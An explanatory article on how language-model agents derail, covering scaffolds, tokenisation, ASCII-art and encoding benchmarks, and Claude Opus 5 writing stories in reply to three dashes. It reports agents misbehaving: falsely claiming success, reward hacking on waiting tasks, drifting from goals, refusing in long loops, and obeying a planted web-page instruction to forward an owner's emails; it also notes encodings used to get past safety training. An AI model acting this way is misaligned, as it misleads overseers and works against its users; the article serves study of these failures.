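# Derailment of language-model agents by unusual inputs and in long runs

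## How an agent reads, writes and can lose its task

A language-model agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Agents often fail because a task is too hard. Derailment is a different failure, in which the agent stops working on the task and instead repeats itself, makes threats, tells stories or produces nothing. It can happen on tasks that the same model handles well in another run.

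A blogger sent Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a message of only three dashes, and it replied with a 10,601-character short story about a woman named Marisol (Austin's Nerdy Things, *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*). *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulation in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ran a vending machine, failed to restock it and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, the agent emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime.

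The story was a reply to the first message, whereas the email to the FBI came at message 359 of a run in which the most unusual input was a delivery date. Understanding how both can happen requires knowing what a model receives when it "reads" something.

### Tokens, turns and the assistant

Software splits text into tokens, chunks of characters that the model handles as single units, and replaces each token with its integer index in the model's vocabulary. Given a sequence of these integers, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. An agent writes everything this way, including plans, shell commands and letters.

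The model learns to continue text during pre-training, in which developers show it the opening of a document (a book, a piece of code, a forum thread) and adjust it to predict what comes next. A model with only this training is called a base model. It has not been trained to always answer questions, so it may well follow an exam question with another exam question.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain how developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot. Developers format the input as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, and the model continues it from the point where the assistant would speak. Early versions began with sample conversations, fourteen in one case, to make a helpful answer the most likely continuation. Post-training then adjusts the model on such dialogues, rewarding helpful and accurate replies and discouraging bad ones. Marks and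 his co-authors argue that the result is still a text predictor and that the assistant is one of many characters it learned to write, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, the same process produces both a short story and a polite request for clarification, and the text so far determines which one appears.

Special tokens are the main signal to a model that its input is a conversation. OpenAI's guide to the format of its gpt-oss models lists them. One token opens a message, another separates the header from the content, and another closes the message. The header names a role, which may be system, developer, user, assistant or tool. To get an answer, the software puts the user's question between these markers and then opens an assistant message without closing it, which the model continues. The model ends with one token if its answer is finished and a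 different one if it is calling a tool. OpenAI warns that the models will not work correctly without this format.

A few tokens in one long sequence separate the user's text from the model's own. The model has learned to tell the two apart, but it can still confuse them. In two test runs at Austin's Nerdy Things, Claude began to reason about text it had just written as if a user had sent it. In one of those runs, Claude had invented a user message and went on to answer it.

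### One turn of the loop

The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the prompts, the tools, the memory and the limits on how long a run may last. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the scaffold of OpenAI's coding agent with an example small enough to follow in full.

Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Codex builds a prompt that starts with general instructions, a list of the available tools, and notes on which folders the agent may write to and which directory it is working in. The user's request goes at the end. The model generates some reasoning and then a tool call to run the command that prints the README. The model cannot run commands itself, so Codex runs this one and queries the model again with a new prompt, which is the old prompt unchanged, followed by the reasoning, the call and the contents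 of the file. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call, and control then returns to the user. If the user complains that something is missing from the diagram, Codex adds the complaint to the end and sends the model the whole prompt again.

By the second step, the model is working from text that nobody wrote for it. The README in Bolin's example begins with HTML for centring an install command, which is irrelevant to diagrams but is included in the model's input anyway. The input also includes the model's own earlier output, with nothing to mark which parts are right or wrong.

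Scaffolds differ in how much of a model's own text they return to it. OpenAI's guide tells developers to keep old reasoning while tool calls are under way and drop it once the model has given a final answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, used a scaffold that returned the agent's comments and tool calls but never its reasoning. As is common, the scaffold also inserted a user message telling the model to carry on whenever it produced a message without a tool call. An agent that had given up therefore still had to write something, which also became input. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an extreme case in which there is no outside task and the output of each cycle becomes the input of the next.

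A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account in one call, including its output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. One remedy is to cut off the oldest part of the history. Backlund and Petersson's shopkeeping agents saw only the last 30,000 tokens of theirs, plus whatever they had stored in a scratchpad or database and looked up again. Codex instead uses compaction, which replaces the full record with a shorter list of items representing the conversation once a set threshold is passed. In an early version, this was a summary that the model wrote on request. With either method, the agent continues from a partial account of its past. If a mistake gets into the summary, it may remain there after the evidence that would have corrected it has been removed.

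### What counts as derailment

An agent derails when it stops working on its task and starts doing things that no longer serve it. An agent that makes mistakes while still working on the task has not derailed. Derailed agents often produce off-task text, which is output that doesn't help with the task, such as stories, threats, repeated phrases or invented documents. But an agent can also write a paragraph of off-task text and immediately return to the task, without having derailed.

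Researchers classify this kind of failure differently. MAST, a published list of 14 failure modes, includes task derailment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) groups that entry with actions that contradict the agent's reasoning, because both depart from something explicit. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists six failure modes, none of which is task derailment. Under that scheme, the letter to the FBI would probably have to go under unfollowed instructions, along with much milder failures, and that category is too broad to help explain why an agent writes to the FBI.

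An ordinary wrong answer is the easiest failure to distinguish from derailment. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) describes it as output in the correct format with the wrong content. The vending-machine agents made a typical error of this kind when they treated an order as delivered on the morning of its expected date, though the goods could arrive later that day, and sent a helper to stock items that were not there. They were still trying to run the business, though badly. In another Sonnet run, the agent blamed its poor sales on the machine's location and began to look into permits for a new site. Backlund and Petersson count this among the runs that veered off course, but the agent was still trying to sell things, so it seems fairer to call this a bad strategy, at least at the start.

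Goal drift is a gradual shift from the assigned objective to another one, which the agent then pursues coherently. AI Village, a project that gives several models long, open-ended goals, reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets. A drifting agent's steps can each look productive and reasonable, so the drift can be detected only by comparing them with the original instructions.

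In reward hacking, an agent pursues a high score but skips the work the score is meant to measure. Microsoft designed SentinelBench, a set of 100 web tasks in which an agent waits for a condition to come true, to guard against this. An agent that knew the simulation stopped after ten minutes could declare success in the last few seconds, whether or not the condition had come true. So in 20 of the tasks the condition never comes true, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end.

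The UK AI Security Institute found that one model, which it calls B4, did not engage with at least 30% of its cybersecurity exercises. The records of those attempts ran to about 800 messages each, and nearly all of the model's messages were versions of the same apology. An apology that declines the task is a refusal, but repeating it for that long looks more like a loop. The scaffold was partly responsible, because it did not end the attempt when the model declined.

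The last category is obedience to a planted instruction. Suppose an agent opens a web page to compare prices and finds an instruction there to forward its owner's emails to a stranger. An agent that complies is still acting coherently, but for whoever planted the instruction instead of for its owner. OpenAI's role hierarchy is meant to resolve such conflicts by ranking text from tools below instructions from the developer and the user. The story about Marisol belongs in a different category because three dashes contain no instruction.

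It is hard to say whether an agent is derailed if, hypothetically, it has ordered stock, has nothing to do until the stock arrives, and writes a poem.

Models do write poems when they have no task. In *Does AI Get Bored?*, Kellogg (2025) told various models that they had ten hours and nothing to do, then sent them only the remaining time. Many began sending near-copies of their previous message, while some wrote poems, usually about time. Because these models had no task, the result is weak evidence about how an agent with one would behave. Poems may also be useful to an agent. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, agents in the AI Village leave messages for later versions of themselves, and these handoff notes sometimes include poems.

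By the definitions above, the poem is off-task text unless it contains something the agent will need. The run has derailed if the agent keeps writing verse after the goods arrive, but not if it checks for the delivery and stocks the machine when it comes. One cannot tell which from the poem alone, though the poem can affect the next step because it stays in the context as input. In one of Backlund and Petersson's runs, a model that had declared its business a failure offered to write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine, even though its goods had been delivered. That run had derailed, although the agent later found the stock and made some sales.

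### Two routes, and the evidence for them

An agent can lose its task because of an unusual input or because of its accumulated history. An unusual string, such as a bare divider, can set off unrelated text at once, with no history needed. In long runs, each input may be ordinary, and the problem develops over many steps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, treats the accumulation of context as a bottleneck separate from planning and tool use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* offers a more specific working hypothesis that errors become more frequent after earlier errors, that they start well before symptoms show, and that derailment is unrelated to how much context the model can hold. The two accounts are compatible if derailment depends on what the context contains rather than how full it is.

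The routes can also combine. A long run takes in more files, logs and web pages, so it has more chances to meet a strange string, and both the string and the model's reaction to it stay in the context until the scaffold removes them. A web page with a banner in ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters, could derail a run this way. There seems to be no first-hand public account of ASCII art derailing a long agent run, so the link is inferred from experiments on single prompts and from long runs that went wrong for other reasons. Similar caution applies to the three dashes, because those calls had no system prompt, the standing instructions that normally open an agent's context.

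Different kinds of evidence on derailment support different claims. Controlled experiments are the best guide to causes because they change one thing, hold the rest fixed and repeat the trial. Benchmarks score many models on the same task. They can show how often things go wrong, but they are less useful for explaining why, and the number of runs may be small. Vending-Bench, for example, ran each model five times, with simulated customers and suppliers. Developers' reports describe systems in real use, such as the small shop that Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 operate in its San Francisco office. The customers were real, but the shop is a single case and the company chooses what to publish.

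A user's anecdote shows that something can happen. The three-dashes case began as screenshots on the social network X, and a blogger then ran something closer to an experiment, making 1,369 calls and varying the input. The results need some caution because Claude ran the tests on itself and drafted the analysis, but they do show that one screenshot is weak evidence of how the model usually responds. Ten identical messages of three dashes drew replies ranging from 17 to 4,867 tokens.

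A case from early 2025 may also describe a fault that newer models no longer have. AI Village, for example, has not seen o3's failures in the later GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5, however, came out more recently, in July 2026.

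## ASCII art, coded text and other unusual encodings

People recognise a picture made of keyboard characters by its shape, but a model receives it as one long sequence, with line breaks between the rows, and has to work out which marks sit above which. Other encodings hide different information. Base64, for example, hides the words, and when a letter is replaced with a look-alike, the model can't see that the two look the same.

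### From a picture to a string

Suppose a picture is 40 characters wide and every row is padded with spaces to the full width. Two marks that touch horizontally are next to each other in the string, but two that touch vertically are 41 characters apart, counting the line break. Many pictures leave out the spaces at the ends of rows, so this distance changes from row to row.

Tokenisation makes the distances less regular still. Here is a small letter H:

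```
#   #
#   #
#####
#   #
#   #
```

Counting in characters, each mark in an upright comes exactly six places after the mark above it. But tokenisers often merge runs of spaces or of a repeated symbol. Real tokenisers differ, but one might split the letter like this:

| Row | Possible tokens | Left upright | Right upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `#`, two spaces, a space with `#`, line break | token 1 | token 3 |
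| 2 | `#`, two spaces, a space with `#`, line break | token 5 | token 7 |
| 3 | `#####`, line break | token 9 | token 9 |
| 4 | `#`, two spaces, a space with `#`, line break | token 11 | token 13 |
| 5 | `#`, two spaces, a space with `#` | token 15 | token 17 |

The steps down the left upright are now 4, 4, 2 and 4 tokens, and those down the right one are 4, 2, 4 and 4. Both uprights pass through token 9, which stands for five marks. The token's index doesn't show this, so the model has to have learned it in training.

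If a mark is in the *a*-th token of a row and the mark below it is in the *b*-th token of the next row, they are *n* − *a* + *b* tokens apart, where *n* is the number of tokens in the first row, including its line break. This distance stays the same down the picture only if the rows split into tokens in the same way, which mostly happens when they contain the same characters.

A model could in principle undo all this, because it also gets information about each token's position. Most current models encode position with RoPE, which makes it easy to look back a fixed number of tokens but harder to look back a number that the model must first work out.

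*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a very simple task of this sort, copying a string. If the model writes the copy on the line below, each character matches the one directly above it, and the distance back to that character depends on the length of the string. The model can keep track of its place, or it can search the original for the last few characters it wrote and copy what comes next. Matching goes wrong when the original repeats itself, because the same few characters appear in many places.

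Wen and colleagues proved that a model with a single layer and RoPE cannot copy every string of zeros and ones up to length five, while two layers are enough. Large models have enough layers to keep track of position, but training seems to leave them with a mixture of position tracking and pattern matching. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on a substantial share of strings between 128 and about 4,000 tokens long, and their accuracy on the longer ones was often well below 50%. In another test, the strings were a short block repeated to a length of 1,000 with some random changes, and the models copied less accurately when there were fewer changes. The strings were deliberately repetitive, so the results don't show that models garble ordinary text, but ASCII art also contains long runs of repeated spaces and dashes.

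The proposed remedy, 2D-RoPE, gives every token a row number and a column number and starts a new row at each line break. One-layer models with this change copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those they were trained on. But the column number counts tokens rather than characters, so the right upright of the H above would still be misaligned, in columns 3, 3, 1, 3 and 3. *Dwarf Fortress and Claude's ASCII art blindness*, a blog post about trying to get a model to read a game screen, suggests tokens of equal width as well as two-dimensional positions. Both are probably necessary for pictures.

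### How well models recognise ASCII art

*Testing the Depth of ChatGPT's Comprehension via Cross-Modal Tasks Based on ASCII-Art* (Bayani, 2023) cites an early experiment in which ChatGPT identified 8% of 50 drawings and people identified 94%. Two larger benchmarks have since used multiple-choice questions.

*ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,526 pictures of 359 concepts, all by human artists, from online galleries and existing datasets. The team removed words from the pictures so that a model could not read the answer. The model picks what each picture shows from four options, so guessing gets 25%. Three people who each tried 100 pictures averaged 98%. The team tested more than 50 models and gave them each picture as text, as a rendered image or, where a model accepts images, as both. *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar four-option test with 5,135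 pictures in 752 classes.

The scores below are percentages, averaged over concepts or classes.

| Model | Benchmark | Text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ASCIIEval | 55.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ASCIIEval | 50.7 | 83.1 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | ASCIIEval | 43.4 | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | ASCIIEval | 31.3 | 40.4 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o | ASCIIBench | 80.2 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | ASCIIBench | 62.4 | 84.1 | 73.8 |
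| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ASCIIBench | 57.0 | 76.9 | 76.9 |

Every model in the table did better with an image than with text, and none did better with both than with the image alone. Open-source language models did much worse from text, scoring between 23% and 36% on ASCIIEval, and many were barely above guessing.

GPT-4o scored 43% on ASCIIEval and 80% on ASCIIBench when given the art as text, and the two results are hard to reconcile. Some of the gap may arise because ASCIIEval takes its wrong answers from the same group as the right one. A cat may be listed with other animals, for example, so a rough impression of the picture is less useful. Oddly, the older GPT-4o-mini also beat GPT-5-mini from text on ASCIIBench, by 78% to 62%. Either benchmark may be a poor measure of how well a model handles ASCII art in general.

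Accuracy also depended on the size of the picture. When models received the ASCII art as text, they did best on small pictures. Jia and colleagues suggest that the distinguishing features of a small picture often lie within a few consecutive characters, such as the brackets and quotation marks of a dog's face, so the model can recognise them without working out the layout. In a large picture the same features spread over many rows. When models received the art as images, they did better on larger pictures, because these look more like ordinary images, though accuracy levelled off or fell above about 800 characters.

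Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, helped little with text. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, went from 28% to 26% accuracy after training on pictures and their correct answers. Jia and colleagues then had GPT-5 write explanations that pointed out local features, and kept the 6,309 that ended in the right answer. Training the model on those raised its accuracy to 36%. They doubt that the model learned to perceive layout, and think it memorised fragments and learned to recombine them.

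Fine-tuning on images worked far better. It raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that accepts images, from 35% to 76%, and training only the part that processes images produced nearly all of the gain. Even without training, the model reached 52% when the image resolution was too low for it to make out individual characters, apparently because it had been reading the characters instead of looking at the picture they formed.

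The newest model in ASCIIEval is GPT-5, from August 2025. Nobody seems to have published scores on either benchmark for models from 2026, which may well do better. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 12 points on text input, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its predecessor by 17. Another gain of that size would raise the best text score to around 70%, still far below human performance. The copying failures of GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries suggest that newer models still have the underlying trouble with position, though copying a string is a different task from recognising a drawing.

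### Plain grids

A model may fail on ASCII art because it cannot follow the layout or because the drawing is too abstract. *Stuck in the Matrix* (Bai, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested layout without drawings by asking models which quarter of a grid of dots contained an X. GPT-4.1 got 86% right on the five smallest grids and 35% on the five largest, which went up to 300 by 300. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, fell from 98% to 61%. The errors came mostly from misjudging the X's position, since the models usually named the correct quarter for the position they had estimated.

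The same models also looked for hidden words in grids of letters. They did best on words that ran from left to right and worst on vertical words, and they found almost nothing in the largest grids. Claude still nearly always claimed to have found the word. Such false claims are a problem in agents, because an agent that thinks it has read the screen correctly has no reason to check it again.

Bai and colleagues then changed how the grids split into tokens by removing the spaces between characters. In OpenAI's models, each dot had been a separate token, but without the spaces up to 32 dots merged into one. The models had fewer items to count, and they found the X more often. In the word search, the letters merged into chunks that cut across the hidden word, and accuracy dropped faster as the grid grew.

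This is fairly direct evidence that tokenisation matters. Tokenisation isn't the whole explanation, though, because neither listing every letter with its row and column nor asking for step-by-step reasoning helped with the word search.

Small, tidy ASCII layouts can help a model answer spatial questions. In *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) described arrangements of up to eight objects and asked how two of them were placed relative to each other. GPT-4.1 answered 86% correctly from the description, 90% from an ASCII grid and 93% from both. When it had to draw the grid itself before answering, it got 84%, because its drawings were often wrong. It scored 72.5% at putting grids into words but only 53.6% at drawing them. An agent may therefore do worse with a map it draws itself than with a correct one from its scaffold, at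 least when the map is small.

### Base64, ciphers and look-alike letters

These benchmarks did not test coded text, so most of what we can say about it is based on how tokenisers work rather than on measured accuracy.

Base64 is a standard way to carry files through systems that accept only text, and agents come across it in emails, web pages and configuration files. It turns every three bytes into four characters. The word "cat" on its own becomes `Y2F0`, but "the cat" becomes `dGhlIGNhdA==`, which doesn't contain `Y2F0` because "cat" now starts at a different point in a group of three bytes. The tokeniser then splits the result into chunks that may not line up with the groups of four characters. A program can recover the text exactly, but the model no longer receives the familiar tokens for words, and there is no single encoded form of each word for it to learn.

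A simple cipher keeps more of the structure. If every letter moves one place along the alphabet, "the cat" becomes "uif dbu", with the same spaces and word lengths. This is hard to decode because the model probably processes "the" as a single token, but has to work through "uif" letter by letter, using pieces that rarely occur in normal text.

When letters are separated by spaces, as in "c a t", each letter usually gets its own token, so the tokens show the spelling but no single token represents the word. The closest evidence on how this affects models comes from Bai and colleagues' word search, where models did better with spaced letters than with unspaced ones. But the task was to find the positions of letters, not to read a spaced-out sentence.

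Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains many letters that look alike. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are hard for a reader to tell apart but have different numbers, so swapping one for the other breaks up the word's usual token. People can still read the word easily because they see the letters' shapes, which the model doesn't receive, as with ASCII art. Ordinary tools don't receive the shapes either. If an agent searches a file for a name that contains a Cyrillic letter, and the file has the Latin one, the search will find no match and the agent may conclude that the name isn't there.

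This kind of loss is less of a problem for unusual scripts. A tokeniser has long tokens for text that was common when it was built, and it breaks rare scripts into small pieces, sometimes several for a single character. The model still receives all the information but has been trained on less text in this form. The text also takes more tokens, so an agent working in such a script fills its context window sooner.

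Unlike the models in these tests, an agent with access to a shell can decode Base64 with a standard command or copy a long string with a program, instead of generating the result token by token. This only helps if the agent uses the shell.

People have also used unusual encodings, including ASCII art, to get past models' safety training.

### When misreading becomes derailment

An agent might misread a layout and carry on with its job, become fixated on decoding it, or abandon the task. A misreading alone is an ordinary mistake rather than derailment, even if it causes the run to fail.

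Misreading is well documented in games displayed as text characters. Bai and colleagues noticed that models playing 2048 and Connect 4 on text boards understood the strategy but still made invalid moves because they misread the board. In the *Dwarf Fortress* post, Claude received the game's screen through a program that lets software read and control a terminal, and it had trouble with the map. According to the post, people also find a Dwarf Fortress map hard to read.

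NetHack, a dungeon game that draws walls, doors and monsters as text characters, has been a popular test for agents. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes an agent based on GPT-4 that did worse than a program with hand-written rules. The paper's explanations include confusing observations, ambiguous instructions and a lack of explicit feedback, so the map is only one possible cause.

More recent researchers have supplemented the ASCII map with other input. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses software that supplies both the map and a description of each scene in words.

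Replacing the map with an image may not help. In *BALROG*, a benchmark of several games, some models played worse when they could see pictures of the game (Paglieri et al., 2025). This looks like the opposite of the ASCIIEval result, but ASCIIEval tested models on naming drawings rather than choosing moves. The NetHack agents in *BALROG* also had a text description whether or not they saw images.

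Some recent models still do very badly at such games. *Leaderboard*, a web page labelled experimental, lists scores for Rogue, a game similar to NetHack. In the best of five attempts, DeepSeek V4 Flash collected 23 pieces of gold and Claude Haiku 4.5 collected 5, against 923 for a hand-written program. The page covers only small models. Each attempt had a ten-minute limit, which probably favours a program that can move much faster than a language model, so the gap does not reflect only how well the models read the screen.

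Poor reading does not always ruin an agent's play. In *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026), agents often could not state their own coordinates, but some still played well, perhaps because they knew what was next to them.

Outside games, agents are more likely to encounter layout in tables and diagrams. Jia and colleagues found that models with higher ASCIIEval scores also tended to do better on a benchmark of questions about tables (a correlation of 0.78). The two tasks may rely on a shared skill, though stronger models do better at most things. Wen and colleagues asked models to convert a comma-separated list of 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list, a task close to routine office work, and frontier models often got it wrong.

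Bayani points out that people on help forums draw circuits and flowcharts with text characters, and programmers put similar diagrams in code comments. A coding agent could misread one of these diagrams, but it can usually check the diagram against the code.

Fixation is harder to establish, although game agents certainly get stuck. *AutoMem* (2026) describes successive versions of a scaffold for MiniHack, a set of small tasks based on NetHack. The first revision added a warning whenever the agent paced back and forth or repeated a move. A later one fixed how the scaffold read the map, which its hints to the agent relied on. In one task, for instance, the symbol `#` stood for a bar that the agent could not pass through. An agent can therefore act on a misreading made by its scaffold.

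Agents also get stuck when a prompt describes their surroundings in words instead of showing a map. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), seven agents based on a small model had to clean up dirt with a beam. Their prompt told them where they were, which way they were facing and where the nearest dirt was. In 5,250 calls, they fired the beam 95.8% of the time and otherwise did nothing. They never turned to face the dirt, and they fired even when no dirt was in view. Further training by trial and error raised the share of calls in which they fired to 98.4%. The agents in Hugging Face's *TextQuests*, a benchmark of long text adventures, likewise repeated earlier actions and got lost in a maze that the game describes in prose.

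An agent's repeated moves therefore don't prove that it has misread a map. To find out, evaluators would have to run the same game with the same information in different formats. They can test other agents this way too.

An agent could also derail by fixating on decoding, spending step after step working out what a picture or string means long after the answer has stopped mattering to the task. The closest evidence comes from *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, where smaller models fell into repetitive reasoning loops that made it hard to extract a move from their output. Nothing links those loops to an attempt to decode the layout, so this form of derailment is still inferred.

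If misreading an ASCII layout leads an agent to abandon its task, it probably does so by corrupting the agent's memory. *Constructing coherent spatial memory in LLM agents through graph rectification* (2025) reports that small early errors in the maps that agents build can spread unnoticed and show up as contradictions only much later. By then, the screen that the agent misread may no longer be in its context. It is unknown whether an agent in that position would abandon its task or just play badly.

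Scaffolds can reduce this risk. The NetHack version of *AutoMem* keeps one entry for each square of the map, so a new sighting replaces the old one. In *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, James describes software that updates a map after every step and has the agent consult it before the next. With this software, Claude Opus 5 became the first model to finish a text dungeon that earlier models had attempted. James had adjusted the software the night before, so the success may not be due entirely to the model.

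## Fragments, repeated words and rare tokens that trigger unrelated text

Claude Opus 5 sometimes answered three dashes in a row with a short story, even though such dashes are much easier to read than ASCII art and appear constantly in training data. Anthropic released the model on 24 July 2026, and Willison (2026) described the early reaction as positive in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Three days after the release, X users were sharing screenshots of replies that began mid-sentence.

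Two similar failures date from 2023. Certain rare tokens made OpenAI's models answer with the wrong word or an insult, and ChatGPT drifted into unrelated text when asked to repeat one word forever. People found all three failures with single prompts, not in long agent runs.

### Which messages set it off

The blog Austin's Nerdy Things used Claude to send 649 messages to Opus 5 through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, and then 720 through Anthropic's own API. One batch of 72 Bedrock calls compared short inputs sent without a system prompt.

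| Input | Mean length of reply (tokens) |
|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 |
| Ten dashes | 1,399 |
| `---` | 1,326 |
| `___` | 666 |
| `===` | 464 |
| `***` | 254 |
| `<hr>`, `...`, `1.`, `>` and similar | 84–223 |
| `--` | 96 |
| `-` | 91 |
| `hi` | 34 |

Claude replied to two dashes by saying that the message looked empty. It often replied to three dashes or a bare `##` with a whole document, such as the log of a deep-sea research station, an essay on the word "brake" or a fragment of fiction in Portuguese. A surprising number of the documents were about maps and mapmakers.

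The blogger thinks the trigger is Markdown, a set of conventions for formatting plain text. In Markdown, `##` opens a heading and `---` draws a horizontal line. The HTML code for the same line, `<hr>`, had no effect, so the idea of a dividing line can't be enough to make the model write a document.

But the rule doesn't quite fit the blogger's own results. A single dash is valid Markdown for an empty bullet point and `>` opens a quotation, but neither triggered anything. `===` on its own means nothing in Markdown, yet the replies to it averaged 464 tokens. The effect may depend on how often a string comes just before a long passage in the model's training documents.

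The exact order of the inputs may also be partly chance, because each one got only about five calls on average and replies to the same input varied enormously. Later tests confirmed that three dashes often lead to documents, but the difference between `##` and `---` is not reliable.

### Continuing an unfinished document

Some replies started in the middle of a word. One began "'d like you to write", which looks like the end of a user's request. The blogger thought that the software that wraps each message in special tokens might have leaked hidden text, or that the model might have been continuing what the user had typed.

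To find out, the blogger sent the first two lines of a blog post's settings, in a simple format called YAML that many websites put at the top of a page:

```
---
layout: post
```

One reply began with `_id:`, which turns the user's last word, "post", into `post_id`, a plausible name for another setting. A different reply began with ": draft" and continued with settings for an unfinished poem and a note in which the supposed author wondered whether the poem was about the house or themselves. Austin's Nerdy Things rejected the explanation that the replies were leaked text, because leaked text would not depend on the last word the user typed.

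The test rules out leaked text but not another software fault. If the special token that closes the user's message were missing, the model would naturally continue that message. In a forum discussion that Young started, a commenter offered a similar explanation for an odd Claude reply, suggesting that Claude had misread or garbled the input in a way that broke the tags, and then wrote as if it were still inside the user's message.

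Another of the blogger's tests makes a missing token unlikely. When the message was "The quick brown fo", all 12 replies said it seemed to have been cut off. When the message was a block of settings that broke off after `title: The Carto`, Claude continued the document. A missing token should have affected the replies to both messages. More probably, the special tokens reached the model but influenced it less than the appearance of the text did.

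*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a forum post, gives much the same explanation for a different trigger, the words "see the below" followed by a dash. Its author first thought that Claude was showing other users' messages, but later decided it was completing an unfinished prompt, as a base model would. When the author asked to "see the math proof below", Claude wrote a proof, though not a very good one. Prompting methods from before ChatGPT, which had users write the opening of the document they wanted, worked well again.

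This agrees with the view of Marks and colleagues that the assistant is only one of the characters a model can write. When little in the prompt indicates that an assistant should reply, the model may write as the user or as the author of a blog.

The users Opus 5 invented still wrote like Claude, favoring the same words, such as "genuinely", so it had not turned back into a base model. Many of these users were in a mental health crisis or trying to talk Claude out of its rules. One commenter on the forum suspected that this material came from safety training. The poster replied that people are more likely to share such outputs than a cooking recipe, but that these outputs did seem more common than usual.

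The best-fitting explanation is that a model that had completed its post-training continued the text it was given instead of answering it. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this against Opus 5's base model, because the company has not released it.

### The reply that kept saying "Done."

In one test on Bedrock, the blogger had turned off extended thinking, the setting that lets Claude reason privately before it answers. The visible reply still opened with the tag that marks private reasoning. In the text after the tag, Claude correctly concluded that the user's message was empty. Within 1,488 characters, the text contained a good two-sentence reply asking what the user wanted.

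Claude then repeatedly announced that it had finished. Of the 262 lines that contained any text, 195 were shorter than 12 characters. "Done." appeared on 27 lines, "Final." on 23 and "Answer." on 22. Other lines included "End.", "Ship." and "Emit." At character 5,333, Claude wrote that it had clearly got stuck in a loop. It then gave the reply it had drafted about 4,000 characters earlier.

This failure differed from the stories because Claude had interpreted the message correctly and worked out what to reply. It may have had trouble stopping because it was writing its reasoning where the answer should go. Normally a special token ends the reasoning and the answer follows, but here there may have been no clear point at which to switch. This explanation is a guess from one run, and the blogger did not test it.

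The run also shows that an agent in a loop may still have the answer. A scaffold with a tight length limit would have cut the reply off before Claude gave its answer, even though the right words were already in the text.

Stray reasoning tags of this kind appeared in about 1% of the replies. They also appeared in the run where Claude invented a message from a user learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother, then answered it. The message broke off at "Am I", and Claude guessed the rest of the sentence and gave advice on the dough.

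### The effect of a system prompt

Austin's Nerdy Things tested remedies on Anthropic's API, using three dashes as the message. With no system prompt, 7 to 10 of every 12 replies were documents. With a one-line system prompt identifying the model as Claude, in a chat with a user through a messaging interface, all 24 replies asked for clarification instead.

A system prompt consisting only of "You are a helpful assistant." did not have this effect when thinking was disabled, and 9 of 12 replies were still documents. When the blogger combined the same prompt with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason before answering, only 1 of 12 replies was a document. Adaptive thinking without a system prompt did not help, and 10 of 12 replies were documents.

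According to the blogger, the model has to detect that there is a conversation before it can detect that a message is empty, and thinking gives it a chance to do so. The base-model explanation predicts much the same, because a description of a chat makes a chat reply the most likely next text, as the sample conversations in early chatbots did.

These samples are small, so a result of 0 in 24 could still occur fairly easily if the true rate were as high as 10%. The blogger's earlier tests on Bedrock, with only four calls per setting, were misleading. Replies averaged 209 tokens with thinking at its highest setting and 2,794 with thinking disabled, which suggested that thinking fixed the problem. The larger tests on Anthropic's API then showed that thinking alone was not enough.

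The API also refused 10.7% of the 720 calls, nearly always when the input was an unfinished document. It refused the title `# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of` all 12 times, but never refused the versions without the number or with a blacksmith instead of a cartographer. The blogger could not explain this and asked readers for an explanation.

When the API returned a refusal, it withheld text the model had already generated. An agent would then get a blank or nearly blank reply, with no indication of what had gone wrong.

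Most agents have a long system prompt and a list of tools, so three dashes from a user would probably not derail them. Coding agents also read many Markdown files, and a tool may cut one off just after a heading or a block of settings. The model receives that text marked as tool output rather than a user message, and there seem to be no published tests of whether it can derail an agent.

The side calls some scaffolds make, for example to summarise a page or name a file, may be more at risk. Developers sometimes give these calls only a one-line system prompt, and the input may be whatever the previous step produced.

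### Claude's web interface

*What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) reports that Claude can also derail on Anthropic's website. The blogger's results suggest that it should not, because Anthropic tells the model there that it is in a chat. Luke Nicholls, who studies how chatbots reinforce delusions, sent "see the below" and a dash several hundred times from a personal account. Some messages also contained an open reasoning tag and a few words for Claude to continue, such as "The truth is".

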